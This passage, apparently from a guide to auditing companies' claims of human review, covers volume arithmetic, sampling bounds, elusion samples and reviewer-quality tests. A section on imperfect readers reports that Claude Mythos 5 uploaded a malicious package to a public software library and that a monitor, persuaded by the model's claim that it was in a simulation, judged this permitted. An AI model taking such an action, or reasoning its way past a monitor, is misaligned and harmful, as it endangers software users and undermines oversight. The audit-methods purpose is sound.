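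*Revenue and token prices* give a much wider range. OpenAI took in $2 billion a month in March 2026, according to Superlines, or about $64.5 million a day. TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July the company cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.0008, and $64.5 million would buy 81 billion such requests. That estimate is far too high for March, because the price cut came later, other models cost more, and much of the revenue comes from subscriptions. If customers who pay by the token supply only a tenth of the revenue and their average request costs five cents, the low estimate is 129 million requests a day.

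The high value is more than 600 times the low one. That range is too wide to be useful for forecasting, but it may be enough to test a claim of human review, because even the low value of 129 million requests would require about 717,000 reviewers. The true volume is likely to be higher than the low value, because free users add answers without adding revenue.

The revenue figure has to come from the period the claim covers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. In the third quarter it was roughly $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. A checker who used the first-half figure to test a claim about September would probably get about half the right volume, unless prices had changed a great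 deal in between.

Transparency reports can help an auditor estimate the reviewers' capacity. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, along with counts of moderation decisions. The staff figures can be used directly in the formula. The decision counts give only a minimum for the volume, because platforms take no action on most posts.

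*Serial numbers* can give the tightest estimate. The formula used earlier for the hospital letters follows from a short argument. Suppose a company numbers its letters from 1 to N, and a checker sees k of them, drawn at random, the highest of which is m. The k numbers divide the N − k letters that the checker hasn't seen into k + 1 gaps, one below the lowest number, one above the highest, and the rest in between. Since no gap is favored over another, each contains (N − k) / (k + 1) letters on average. The top gap contains N − m letters, so on average

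N − m = (N − k) / (k + 1)

Solving for N gives

N = m + m/k − 1

In a small example, four letters are numbered 1 to 4 and the checker sees two of them, so there are six possible pairs. One pair has 2 as its highest number and gives an estimate of 2 + 2/2 − 1 = 2. Two pairs have 3 as their highest number and give 3.5. The other three include letter 4 and give 5. The six estimates average (2 + 3.5 + 3.5 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 6 = 4, which is the true total, although no single pair gives an estimate of 4.

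The low value for N is m itself, since a letter with that number exists. The high value is the N at which the chance that all k numbers are m or lower, roughly (m/N) to the power k, falls to 5%. With 19 letters and a highest number of 9,500, the high value is about 11,100. With only five letters, it would be about 17,300.

Two numbers with dates can make the estimate unnecessary. If a support ticket opened on June 1 has the number 410,000 and one opened on July 1 has 622,000, the company issued about 212,000 tickets in June. These methods only work if the numbers run in order from a single counter. Anthropic's vulnerability findings have identifiers such as ANT-2026-87DJGDRB, so an outsider can't tell from an identifier how many findings came before it.

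### When the arithmetic refutes a claim

To refute a claim, the checker should make every assumption in the company's favor, using the lowest credible volume, the largest credible staff, and the shortest time in which a person could review an item as the claim describes. If the reviewers would still run out of time, the claim is false as worded. If the result depends on which credible values the checker picks, the arithmetic only raises doubt, and the next step is to ask for payroll records, contractors' invoices, and the times at which reviewers opened and closed each item.

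A company can legitimately answer that it has reviewers the checker didn't know about, or that one decision covered thousands of identical items. The checker should ask for evidence of either. Passing the test is weak evidence that every output was reviewed, because reviewers who had time to read everything may not have done so.

The result can be so extreme that the assumptions hardly matter, as with the American health insurer Cigna. In many states, a doctor has to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reports, based on company documents and interviews with former employees, that software picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match Cigna's list for the diagnosis, and doctors signed off the denials in batches. Over two months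 in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

All 300,000 decisions therefore took about 100 hours of doctors' time. An average reader reads five words in 1.2 seconds, so doctors were not opening patients' files. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system was a way to pay doctors faster for routine procedures and that the patients had already received their treatment. Even if both points are true, a doctor could not have read a file in that time. The company's best defense would be that approving a batch counts as reviewing each claim in it, which would dispute the definition of review rather than the arithmetic.

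The American "robo-signing" scandal is an example of the weaker kind of result. To foreclose on a home, lenders in many states filed affidavits in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the borrower's debt. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified in a December 2009 deposition that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. If he worked 168 hours a month and did nothing else, he had about a minute for each. That pace is suspicious, but a person can compare a few figures with a screen in a minute, so the volume alone couldn't prove the affidavits false. The proof came from his testimony, in which he admitted signing without verifying the facts himself.

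Federal bank regulators later examined 14 mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures. In *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011), they reported that employees had signed affidavits without personal knowledge of the contents, and that servicers had too few staff for the volume of foreclosures. An estimate of how much the staff could handle could have prompted that examination years earlier.

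Even a count of documents per signer can mislead. At the document company DocX, several employees signed as "Linda Green", and one of them, Chris Pendley, described the practice on CBS's *60 Minutes* in 2011. Anyone who compared the number of signatures with one woman's working hours would have found the total impossible and correctly concluded that something was wrong, but would have misunderstood the cause. The equivalent in AI review logs is a shared account, or a script that approves items under an employee's name.

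### A growing backlog

Anthropic's vulnerability program is a rare case in which the volume and the amount of review are both public. The figures below come from a saved copy of Anthropic's May dashboard and the November version, which are 164 days apart. Anthropic defines candidates as all the distinct crashes and suspected flaws that Claude produced, before any triage.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Average change per day |
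|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | +91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | +27 |
| Not reviewed by outside firms | 21,119 | 31,590 | +64 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |

The share of candidates the firms had reviewed doubled, from 8% to 17%, while the number they hadn't reviewed grew by half. Both facts are true, so Anthropic could advertise the first and a critic could cite the second. If candidates continued to be added and reviewed at the same rates, the share reviewed would rise gradually toward 30% and the backlog would keep growing.

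The figure of 91 a day is uncertain because Anthropic changed what it counted. In May the dashboard covered only Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had been using for this work since February. By November it covered all Claude models and included discoveries going back to November 2025, so some of the 14,947 additional candidates may be old findings. Still, new candidates arrived faster than the firms reviewed them unless about 10,500 of the additional candidates were old, or more than that if some of the 4,476 additional reviews were old too.

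The unreviewed candidates also differ from the reviewed ones. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a warning from Echo, a software supply chain company, that the 1,900 reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random sample, so the 90.8% that proved real may reflect only the best candidates. Anthropic's numbers support Echo. By May, according to Anthropic, people had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical, which leaves very few reviews for the other 16,817. The dashboard shows only that no outside firm had checked the unreviewed candidates, so Anthropic's staff may have checked some. But Anthropic says it assessed only "a small number" of the severe findings itself, and its staff would have had to check more than 9,600 candidates for the article's claim of "most" to be wrong.

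Garrity, writing for the security company VulnCheck, estimated in June that working through the backlog would take about 2.4 years. Garrity assumed that the 1,596 reports sent by May 22 had taken roughly 60 days to send, or 26.6 a day, and divided all 23,019 candidates by that pace to get 865 days. But that total includes the 1,596 already sent. The remaining 21,423 would take 2.2 years at the same pace.

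The pace is a bigger problem than the starting count because it includes 1,129 reports that Anthropic sent without validation, which took none of the reviewers' time. At the pace of the 467 validated reports, 7.8 a day, the remainder would take about 7.5 years, or somewhat less if some candidates were false and needed no report. But the firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates, and at that pace they would review the other 21,119 in 1.8 years. The estimate therefore depends on whether "work through" means reviewing candidates or reporting them.

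The 60-day figure is also uncertain. The program began in February, and if the reports took 100 days, Garrity's method gives 3.9 years. All these estimates assume that Claude finds nothing more. By November the backlog was larger, and the firms would have needed 3.2 years at their recent pace just to review it.

Although specialists are scarce, a company could close this shortage by hiring, unlike the chatbot's, because it would not need millions of them. If one specialist can reproduce and write up two findings a day, the firms' work since May would have taken about 19 people working weekdays, and keeping up with new candidates would take about 64.

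The backlog also doesn't contradict a claim that every report sent is reviewed, because the claim doesn't cover candidates until Anthropic sends them. A doctor who reads 100 letters a day from a pile of 10,000 keeps a promise to review every letter sent, as long as the unread ones aren't sent. Such a claim depends on whether outputs are held until someone reviews them, and a chatbot that answers within seconds can't hold its answers for human review.

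Between May and November, the outside firms completed 4,476 reviews and confirmed 4,283 flaws, while Anthropic's total of reports rose by 3,491. Even allowing for the duplicates and withdrawn findings that Anthropic had dropped from that total, the firms may well have had enough capacity to check every report before it went out. At least 2,096 reports went directly to maintainers anyway, so the policy's sentence on review is in doubt because those reports bypassed the firms, not because the firms lacked time.

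By November there was also a backlog after review. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Some of the others were already known or not worth fixing. Anthropic attributes part of the gap to limited capacity, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic also says in its disclosure policy that it aims to pace submissions to suit maintainers.

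The claim about reports therefore depends less on the size of the backlog than on whether a person confirmed each flaw before Anthropic sent the report. A growing backlog is still a useful warning, because it increases the temptation to send reports without review.

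## Sampling for missed items

When the arithmetic doesn't rule out a claim, the checker has to examine individual items. Reading all of them is usually impractical, so the checker draws a random sample and looks for exceptions. If there are none, the checker can calculate an upper bound, which is the highest exception rate compatible with the sample at a stated confidence level.

### How many clean items it takes

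Suppose a share p of the hospital company's letters went out without a doctor's approval. A letter drawn at random has an approval with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n such letters all have one is

(1 − p)^n

If p is 5%, ten letters will all be clean 60% of the time, and a clean sample of ten therefore proves little. The checker wants a sample large enough that, if the exception rate were p, a clean result would occur no more than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

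n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The checker rounds the answer up to the next whole number. The last column of the table applies the results to June's 206,400 letters.

| Exception rate to rule out | Clean items needed | Claim supported at 95% confidence | Unapproved letters still possible in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | At least 95% | About 10,000 |
| 1% | 299 | At least 99% | About 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | At least 99.9% | About 200 |
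| 0.01% | 29,956 | At least 99.99% | About 20 |

The 95% describes how often the method works, not the chance that a particular company's claim is true. If a checker tested many companies that each had an exception rate of exactly 1%, samples of 299 would contain no exceptions at about one company in twenty.

The rule of three is a shortcut for 95% confidence. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3, so the sample size is about 3/p and the upper bound after n clean items is about 3/n. A checker who finds no exceptions in 1,500 letters can put the bound at 3/1,500, or 0.2%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

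The number of letters in the population does not appear in the formula. What matters is the share of exceptions, and removing a few hundred letters from a large pile barely changes the share in what remains. In a small pile, every clean letter the checker removes noticeably raises the share of exceptions among the rest, so a smaller sample is enough. These are the sample sizes needed to rule out a rate of 1% in populations of different sizes:

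| Population | Clean items needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 294 |
| 1 million | 299 |
| 472 million | 299 |

*AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's sampling standard, states that the number of items in a population has "virtually no effect on sample size unless population is very small". A company therefore can't object that a sample of 299 letters is too small because it sends millions, or call a sample impressive merely because it covers a large percentage of a small list.

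### Why no sample can support "every"

In the first row of that table, 1% of 100 items is a single item, and the checker has to examine 95 of the 100. The same proportion applies to any population that contains only one exception, because a random sample of n items from a population of N includes that exception with probability n/N. A 95% chance of finding it therefore requires examining 95% of the population. For June's letters, that means reading 196,080 of the 206,400. A sample of 299 would have about one chance in 690 of including the unapproved letter.

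If all 299 letters in a sample were approved, the auditor can conclude at most that "at least 99% of letters were approved". Raising that figure to 99.9% takes roughly ten times the work, as does each further nine, and sampling can never establish "every". The PCAOB accepts this uncertainty in financial audits because checking everything rarely justifies its cost. Where the uncertainty isn't acceptable, under its standard "the only alternative is to examine all of the data".

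Auditors' usual sample sizes can look reassuring to readers who don't know what they were designed for. In a PCAOB example, an auditor tolerates a 5% failure rate in a control, such as a required approval, and finds no failures in 60 items. The auditor may then conclude that the true rate probably isn't above 5%. That tolerance makes sense in a financial audit, since a payment that nobody approved may still be correct and correctly recorded. But if the claim is that a doctor approves every letter, one missing approval makes it false, even if the letter is correct. If an AI company announces that an auditor tested 60 outputs and found no exceptions, one output in 21 could still have gone unreviewed.

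### Drawing the sample

The checker should draw the sample, because a company that draws it can redraw it until it likes the result. If the exception rate is 1%, about one in twenty samples of 299 letters will contain no exceptions, and a computer can draw twenty samples in less than a second. The company could also search its own database for unapproved letters and leave them out.

The checker should choose the letters only after the period has ended and the company has handed over a fixed list, because reviewers who know in advance which letters will be examined can take special care with those. The checker should then ask to receive their records within hours, since a company that has two weeks to answer has time to create missing approvals. To show that neither side influenced the selection, the checker and the company can agree to generate the random numbers from a public lottery result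 announced after the handover. Anyone with the list can then repeat the draw.

Auditors may also choose items "haphazardly", with neither a deliberate pattern nor random numbers. The PCAOB permits this if every item has an opportunity to be selected, and expects such samples to be at least about as large as efficient statistical ones. Random numbers are better for a disputed claim, because the formula gives a valid bound only when the checker knows each item's chance of selection, and a person choosing by eye may favor entries that are easy to open.

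Some of the chosen letters may have no usable record. The company will probably suggest replacing them, but the checker should keep them in the sample because an unreviewed letter would also have no record. Under the PCAOB's rule for tests of controls, auditors ordinarily count an item they can't test as a failure. If the company can't produce records for four of 299 letters, the checker should report four exceptions, explain that the records were missing, and try to find out why.

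A simple random sample can also miss a small route. Suppose 413 of June's letters (0.2%) went out through an old interface that bypassed the doctors. A random sample of 299 has a 55% chance of containing none of them. If the checker instead draws a few letters from every route, the first one from the old interface exposes the problem. Statisticians call this stratifying, which means dividing the population into groups and sampling each one separately.

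Items can also be grouped by risk. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, and suggests grouping the rest by features such as the controls that apply to them. For the hospital letters, a checker might read every letter that changes a drug dose, then sample the others by hospital, route and time of day. Night and weekend letters should have their own group, because fewer doctors are on duty then.

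Results from different groups can't simply be added together. Suppose the checker draws 200 letters from a route that carries 1% of the volume and 99 from everything else, and all 299 are clean. The upper bound for the whole company is about 3%, not 1%, because only 99 letters came from the group that contains almost all the mail.

### After the first exception

After finding an unapproved letter, the checker should report that the claim is false for that period, then find out how common such letters are. Finding one in a sample of 299 raises the upper bound on their rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To support "at least 99%", the checker would have needed a sample of 473 letters with one exception, or 628 with two.

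If the checker extends the sample to 473 after finding the exception, and accepts the company's claim if the extra 174 letters are clean, the risk of wrongly accepting "at least 99%" rises from 5% to 7.6%. When the true exception rate is 1%, the company passes the first round 5.0% of the time. Another 2.6% of the time, it has exactly one exception in the first round and none in the extension. A checker who wants the option of extending the sample has to plan for it beforehand and use a larger sample from the start.

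The cause of an exception may matter more than the exception rate. The PCAOB asks auditors to distinguish errors from irregularities, because an irregularity ordinarily requires a broader look at its implications. If a server fault released one letter early, the checker can look for other letters the server handled during the fault. If an employee forged a doctor's approval, the other approvals in the sample are suspect too, including those the checker had counted as clean.

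Under ISA 530, the International Standard on Auditing that covers sampling, auditors may treat a failure as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, and only after extra work gives them a high degree of certainty that it doesn't represent the population. Companies often describe a first exception as a one-off, but saying that they have fixed the fault doesn't meet this test. A fix can support a new claim that starts from the date of the repair, which the checker would test with a new sample.

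### Testing month after month

Repeated audits make a lucky result more likely. If a company has a constant exception rate of 1% and a checker draws 299 letters each month, there is about a 46% chance that at least one monthly sample in a year will contain no exceptions. The company could then advertise that result alone. At a company with a rate of only 0.1%, about a quarter of monthly samples would still contain at least one exception, so a single bad month isn't strong evidence that standards have slipped.

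To draw one conclusion about the whole year, the checker can combine the monthly samples, as long as each is in proportion to the month's volume and the plan covers all twelve months from the beginning. Twelve clean samples of 299 contain 3,588 letters, enough to support "at least 99.9%" for the year. If the checker instead wants a separate conclusion about each month, with a total risk of 5% that any of them is wrong, each month gets a twelfth of that risk, which raises the monthly sample from 299 to 546.

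For an audit that runs continuously, a sequential test lets the checker look at the results after every item. Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies. The checker chooses an acceptable exception rate and an unacceptable one, here 0.1% and 1%, and keeps a running ratio of the results' probability at 1% to their probability at 0.1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each approved letter multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each exception multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10.

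The checker accepts the lower rate if the ratio falls to 1/19 and the higher rate if it rises to 19. These limits keep the chance of each kind of mistake near 5%. A company with no exceptions passes after 326 letters. If one exception turns up, the company needs 580 clean letters to pass, and if two turn up among the first 185, it fails immediately. The test can pass a company that has sent an unapproved letter, because it checks only whether the rate of exceptions is tolerable. It also assumes that the rate stays the same, so the checker should start again when the company changes its software or its review staff.

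### Searching what a filter set aside

Some populations are too large for people to read even the most likely items without help. The usual solution is a two-stage search, in which a fast filter goes through everything and a more careful reader examines only what the filter flags. The result then depends on how much the filter missed, which auditors can estimate with an elusion sample, a random sample of the items the filter did not flag.

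Lawyers use elusion samples in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests. A large company may hold millions of emails, so software ranks them and lawyers read those most likely to be relevant. Suppose software sets aside 900,000 of a million documents, and lawyers find 40,000 relevant ones among the other 100,000. They then read a random 1,500 of the 900,000 and find 15 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 1%, which suggests the software missed about 9,000 relevant documents and the search found 40,000 of about 49,000, or 82%.

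A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant items. If the lawyers had found only 3,000 relevant documents, the same 1% rate would mean they had found just 25% of the 12,000 that existed. When relevant items are rare, a huge unread pile can contain more of them than the search found, even at a tiny elusion rate. A company that reports an elusion rate should therefore also report the size of the pile and the number of items found.

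The person reading the sample should not know where each document came from, because someone who knows that a document was discarded expects it to be irrelevant and may read it less carefully. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case against American chicken producers, a January 2018 court order set out a check of 3,000 documents for searches that used software to exclude documents: 2,000 that the software had excluded, 500 that reviewers had marked relevant and 500 that they had marked irrelevant. An expert was to read them without knowing which group each belonged to.

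Legal discovery rules require a reasonable search, so lawyers can defend one that missed some documents. Anthropic's conclusion that its own records contained "no other cases of similar or worse severity" is harder to support by sampling, because a single missed case of that severity would make it false. To reach that conclusion, Anthropic filtered out about 472 million transcripts because they showed no sign of internet access (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

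Suppose a checker read 3,000 of those 472 million, chosen at random, and found no incidents. The upper bound would be 0.1%, or about 470,000 transcripts. The sample couldn't rule out that the filter missed that many, though nobody has reason to think it missed anything close to that. The four known incidents took place in seven runs. If the filter had missed another seven transcripts as serious as those, the sample would have about one chance in 22,000 of including any of them.

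Much larger samples are possible when an AI model does the reading. Reading another 9.2 million transcripts, chosen at random from those the filter had set aside, would roughly double Claude's work in the second stage. If Claude found no incidents in that sample, the filter could still have missed up to about 150, assuming that Claude recognized every incident it read. If the filter had missed only one incident, Claude would have to read 448 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding it.

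A sample of 3,000 is better suited to testing whether the filter recognized internet access. If the filter missed it in 1% of the transcripts it set aside, perhaps because some programs connect without printing a web address, the sample would include about 30 examples. The checker could work out what they had in common and search the whole set for it. Stratifying the sample would also help. All four incidents occurred in evaluations that one outside partner had built, so the checker could have every transcript from that partner's environments read, flagged or not, and sample the rest at random.

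### When the reader overlooks an exception

So far the calculations have assumed that the checker recognizes every exception in the sample. PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognize the errors in them. If the reader catches only a share s of the exceptions, the chance that a random item reveals one falls from p to s × p, and the formula becomes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s × p)

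To rule out an exception rate of 1%, a reader who catches every exception needs 299 clean items, one who catches 80% needs 373, and one who catches half needs 598. In the Anthropic example, if the reader of the 3,000 transcripts would recognize only half of the incidents, the upper bound doubles to about 940,000.

Larger samples can make up for an imperfect reader when exceptions are common, but not when there is only one. A reader who catches 90% of exceptions has a 90% chance of noticing a single exception after reading the entire population, so even a complete check falls short of 95%. If two such readers each check everything and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 99%.

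AI readers may not meet that condition. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a version of Claude that looks for sabotage and reckless behavior in transcripts, would have caught three of the four incidents. It would probably have missed the most serious one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and after reading its reasoning, the monitor concluded that the activity was permitted. When the researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions.

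That monitor was separate from the scan of the 481 million transcripts, which did find the Mythos 5 incident. Its failure still shows that an AI reader can miss a particular kind of incident almost every time, however well it does on others. Rereading such a transcript with the same monitor would probably repeat the mistake. A checker should therefore estimate s separately for each kind of incident and use a second reader that works from different evidence, such as the actions without the model's explanations.

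### Thirty red-teaming transcripts

According to The Next Web, Anthropic's staff read a much smaller sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts after the gap in its biological safeguards, and found no clearly concerning misuse in them. They also read all 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither red-teaming nor Anthropic's own teams. The check was therefore stratified, because staff read one group in full and sampled the other.

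The formula gives an upper bound of 9.5% for 30 clean transcripts drawn from a large group. If staff drew them from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, the bound is slightly lower, and misuse in as many as 34 of the 378 (9%) would be compatible with the clean sample. That bound doesn't cover the 757 flagged transcripts from Anthropic's own teams, because the sample would not have included any of them.

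Whether the sample was clean depends on what counts as an exception. The Next Web doesn't say whether the 30 included any of the handful of ambiguous conversations. If one was included and the checker counts it as an exception, the bound for the 378 rises to about 14%. Missed exceptions are a particular concern here because a malicious contractor's questions would have resembled the assigned work. If staff could recognize only half of such cases, the bound with no exceptions found would be close to 20%.

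Sampling also saved very little work. Reading 199 of the 378 and finding nothing would have brought the bound below 1%, and reading all of them would have removed the sampling uncertainty. Anthropic said the conversations in the affected traffic were mostly short, so reading the remaining 348 would have been a reasonable burden for a company investigating a possible route to biological weapons.

Nobody could read all of the roughly 133 million exchanges that Claude Sonnet 5 did not flag, so an elusion sample would be the right tool for them. If a reader found nothing harmful in a sample of 3,000, the upper bound on harmful exchanges in the whole group would still be about 133,000, and higher if the reader missed some in the sample.

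## Testing whether the reviews were real

The sampling calculations counted a letter as clean whenever the log contained a doctor's approval. But a doctor can click "approve" without opening the letter, and the log entry will look the same as if the doctor had read it. If the company promises review, the checker also has to find out whether the doctors examined the letters.

Four kinds of evidence help show whether the reviews were real: the time reviewers spend on each item, how often they change or reject one, what a second person finds in the same items, and whether reviewers catch faults a tester has planted. Before using any of them, the checker needs to know what counts as a real review.

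### What regulators mean by "meaningful"

British and EU law places special conditions on important decisions about people that a machine makes alone. A company could try to escape those conditions by paying someone to approve the machine's decisions without checking them, so data-protection regulators have had to ask whether the human involvement is meaningful.

Under the UK regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. The company should also keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. Helping to design the system doesn't count as review, because that happens long before any decision about a particular person.

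The ICO applies these criteria to every decision. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, since the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. A rubber-stamped decision is therefore solely automated even if a colleague carefully reviewed the next one.

ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, gives the example of a hiring tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button each time. Most employers in the study believed they had meaningful human involvement, but they couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying on the scores when there were many applications. A checker who averaged the manager's work over all candidates could miss the problem, so it is better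 to examine the reviews of red, amber and green candidates separately.

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, quotes similar EU guidelines from 2018, which say a company can't avoid the rules by "fabricating human involvement". Under those guidelines, a decision is still automated if an employee routinely applies machine-made profiles without influencing the result. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU's highest court went further in 2023, ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that uses it "draws strongly" on it.

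The law here is not fully settled. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledged that the term had not yet been fully defined in EU law. In Britain, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on November 13. Even so, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million in October, largely for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed.

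The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which the person is actively involved and improves the decisions, from "effective" oversight, which has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm. A doctor who reads every letter closely but misses most of the errors has kept a promise to review the letters but broken a promise that review will keep errors from patients. Review times and correction rates mainly test whether reviewers are paying attention, while planted faults also test whether that attention helps them catch errors.

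### Time spent on each item

Review software usually records when a reviewer opens an item and when the reviewer approves it. The checker should ask for the individual times, because an average can hide very short reviews. If a doctor approves half the letters in 2 seconds each and spends 238 seconds on each of the rest, the average is still two minutes.

At the imaginary hospital-letter company, a doctor who approves a 250-word letter in eight seconds would have to read 1,875 words a minute, nearly eight times the average speed. Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim was a more extreme case. Longer letters take longer to read, so a doctor whose review times don't rise with length may be clicking at a steady rhythm instead of reading. Dozens of approvals in the same second suggest a batch or a script.

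Medical studies give some idea of how long real editing takes. The review *For the record*, which covers research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, which found that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. Neither study sets a minimum time for a letter, but a hospital whose doctors need only seconds should be able to explain why its drafts take so much less work.

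Short review times can have innocent explanations. The letter may be a template in which only the date changes, or the doctor may have seen the patient that morning and already know the facts. Some doctors read on paper and open the software only to approve.

Long review times are easy to fake, since a reviewer can leave a letter open without reading it, and the company can disable the "approve" button for the first minute. Opening the patient's record is harder to fake because the hospital keeps its own log of who opened each record. If the company promises that doctors compare letters with records, the checker should compare the company's review log with the hospital's access log.

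### How often reviewers change or reject items

A reviewer who never changes anything may not be reading. To see what the rate of corrections can establish, let f be the share of items with a fault and s the share of those faults that reviewers catch. If reviewers don't "correct" items that were fine, the share they correct is

r = f × s

A correction rate of 2% could mean that 2.5% of letters have faults and doctors catch 80% of them, or that 10% have faults and doctors catch 20%. A very low rate may just mean that the AI writes good letters, and honest reviewers will have less to correct as models improve.

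Comparing reviewers solves part of this problem. If the software assigns letters at random, every doctor receives about the same share of faulty ones. If most doctors then correct about 40 of their 2,000 letters and one corrects 2, the quality of the drafts can't explain the difference.

Published figures allow a rough comparison with other hospitals. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the activity logs of 75 health workers in New York from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI's drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them. A hospital that sends 99% of drafts unchanged would stand out against these results, though today's models are much better than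 the ones in those pilots.

Management can also push the rejection rate down. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to override it. The EDPS reports that the advisers had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they issued, and many staff processed notices without proper review. A checker should therefore ask what happens to a reviewer who rejects many items.

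Reviewers can easily inflate the rate by moving a comma in every tenth letter, so the checker should count only changes that fixed a fault. In 2019, according to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO advised organizations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and couldn't show that they had really assessed its outputs. The second condition matters because a careful reviewer would also routinely agree with a good system.

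### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a second doctor reviews a random sample of letters as the AI wrote them, without seeing the first doctor's verdict or changes. Knowing the earlier verdict could influence the second reading, as it could with an elusion sample.

The AI's draft can influence the second doctor too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research that found people rely less on bad advice when they have to decide before seeing it. For part of the sample, the second doctor could read the patient's record and write down what the letter needs to mention before opening the draft. This should also help the doctor catch omissions, which *For the record* notes may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognize that something is missing.

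Faulty letters are more useful to the checker than how often the two doctors agree, which shouldn't be given much weight. If each doctor approves 98% of letters at random, without reading any, they will agree on about 96%. If the second doctor finds 40 faulty letters and the first had corrected 24 of those, the first doctor's catch rate was about 60%. If the first doctor had corrected 30 faulty letters altogether, the capture–recapture formula gives 30 × 40 / 24 = 50 faulty letters in the sample. The two doctors found 46 between them, which leaves about four that neither noticed. Both doctors probably overlook the same subtle faults, so the true total is likely to be higher than 50 and the catch rate lower than 60%.

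*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a case in which an AI wrote 163 lines of code that passed the project's automated tests, and a developer approved them. A later review under a stricter procedure found two serious faults, including a list of permitted tools that left out five common ones. We can't tell from one file how often this happens, but the case illustrates why passing tests and an approval don't establish that anyone checked the design.

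Two careful doctors can disagree about a letter, with one finding it too blunt and the other thinking it is clear. The checker should therefore decide beforehand what counts as a fault and give disputed letters to a third doctor, who also doesn't know the earlier verdicts. The company can spoil the test by choosing a friendly second reviewer, so the checker should choose the reviewer as well as the letters.

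### Planting faults

A seeded item is an item with a known fault that a tester places in the review queue. Because the tester knows where the faults are, seeding items is the most direct way to measure s, the share of faults that reviewers catch.

Suppose the checker plants 50 faulty letters over two months and the doctors catch 40. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. If the true catch rate were 66%, doctors would catch 40 or more of the 50 about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 90%, they would catch 40 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. Narrowing the interval takes many more planted letters. With 200 letters and 160 catches, it would still run from about 74% to 85%.

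The catch rate lets auditors work out the total number of faulty letters from the correction rate. If the doctors corrected 200 genuine faults in 10,000 letters during the same two months, the total is 200 divided by the catch rate.

| Catch rate | Faulty letters in total | Faulty letters that reached patients |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 222 | 22 |
| 80% | 250 | 50 |
| 66% | 303 | 103 |

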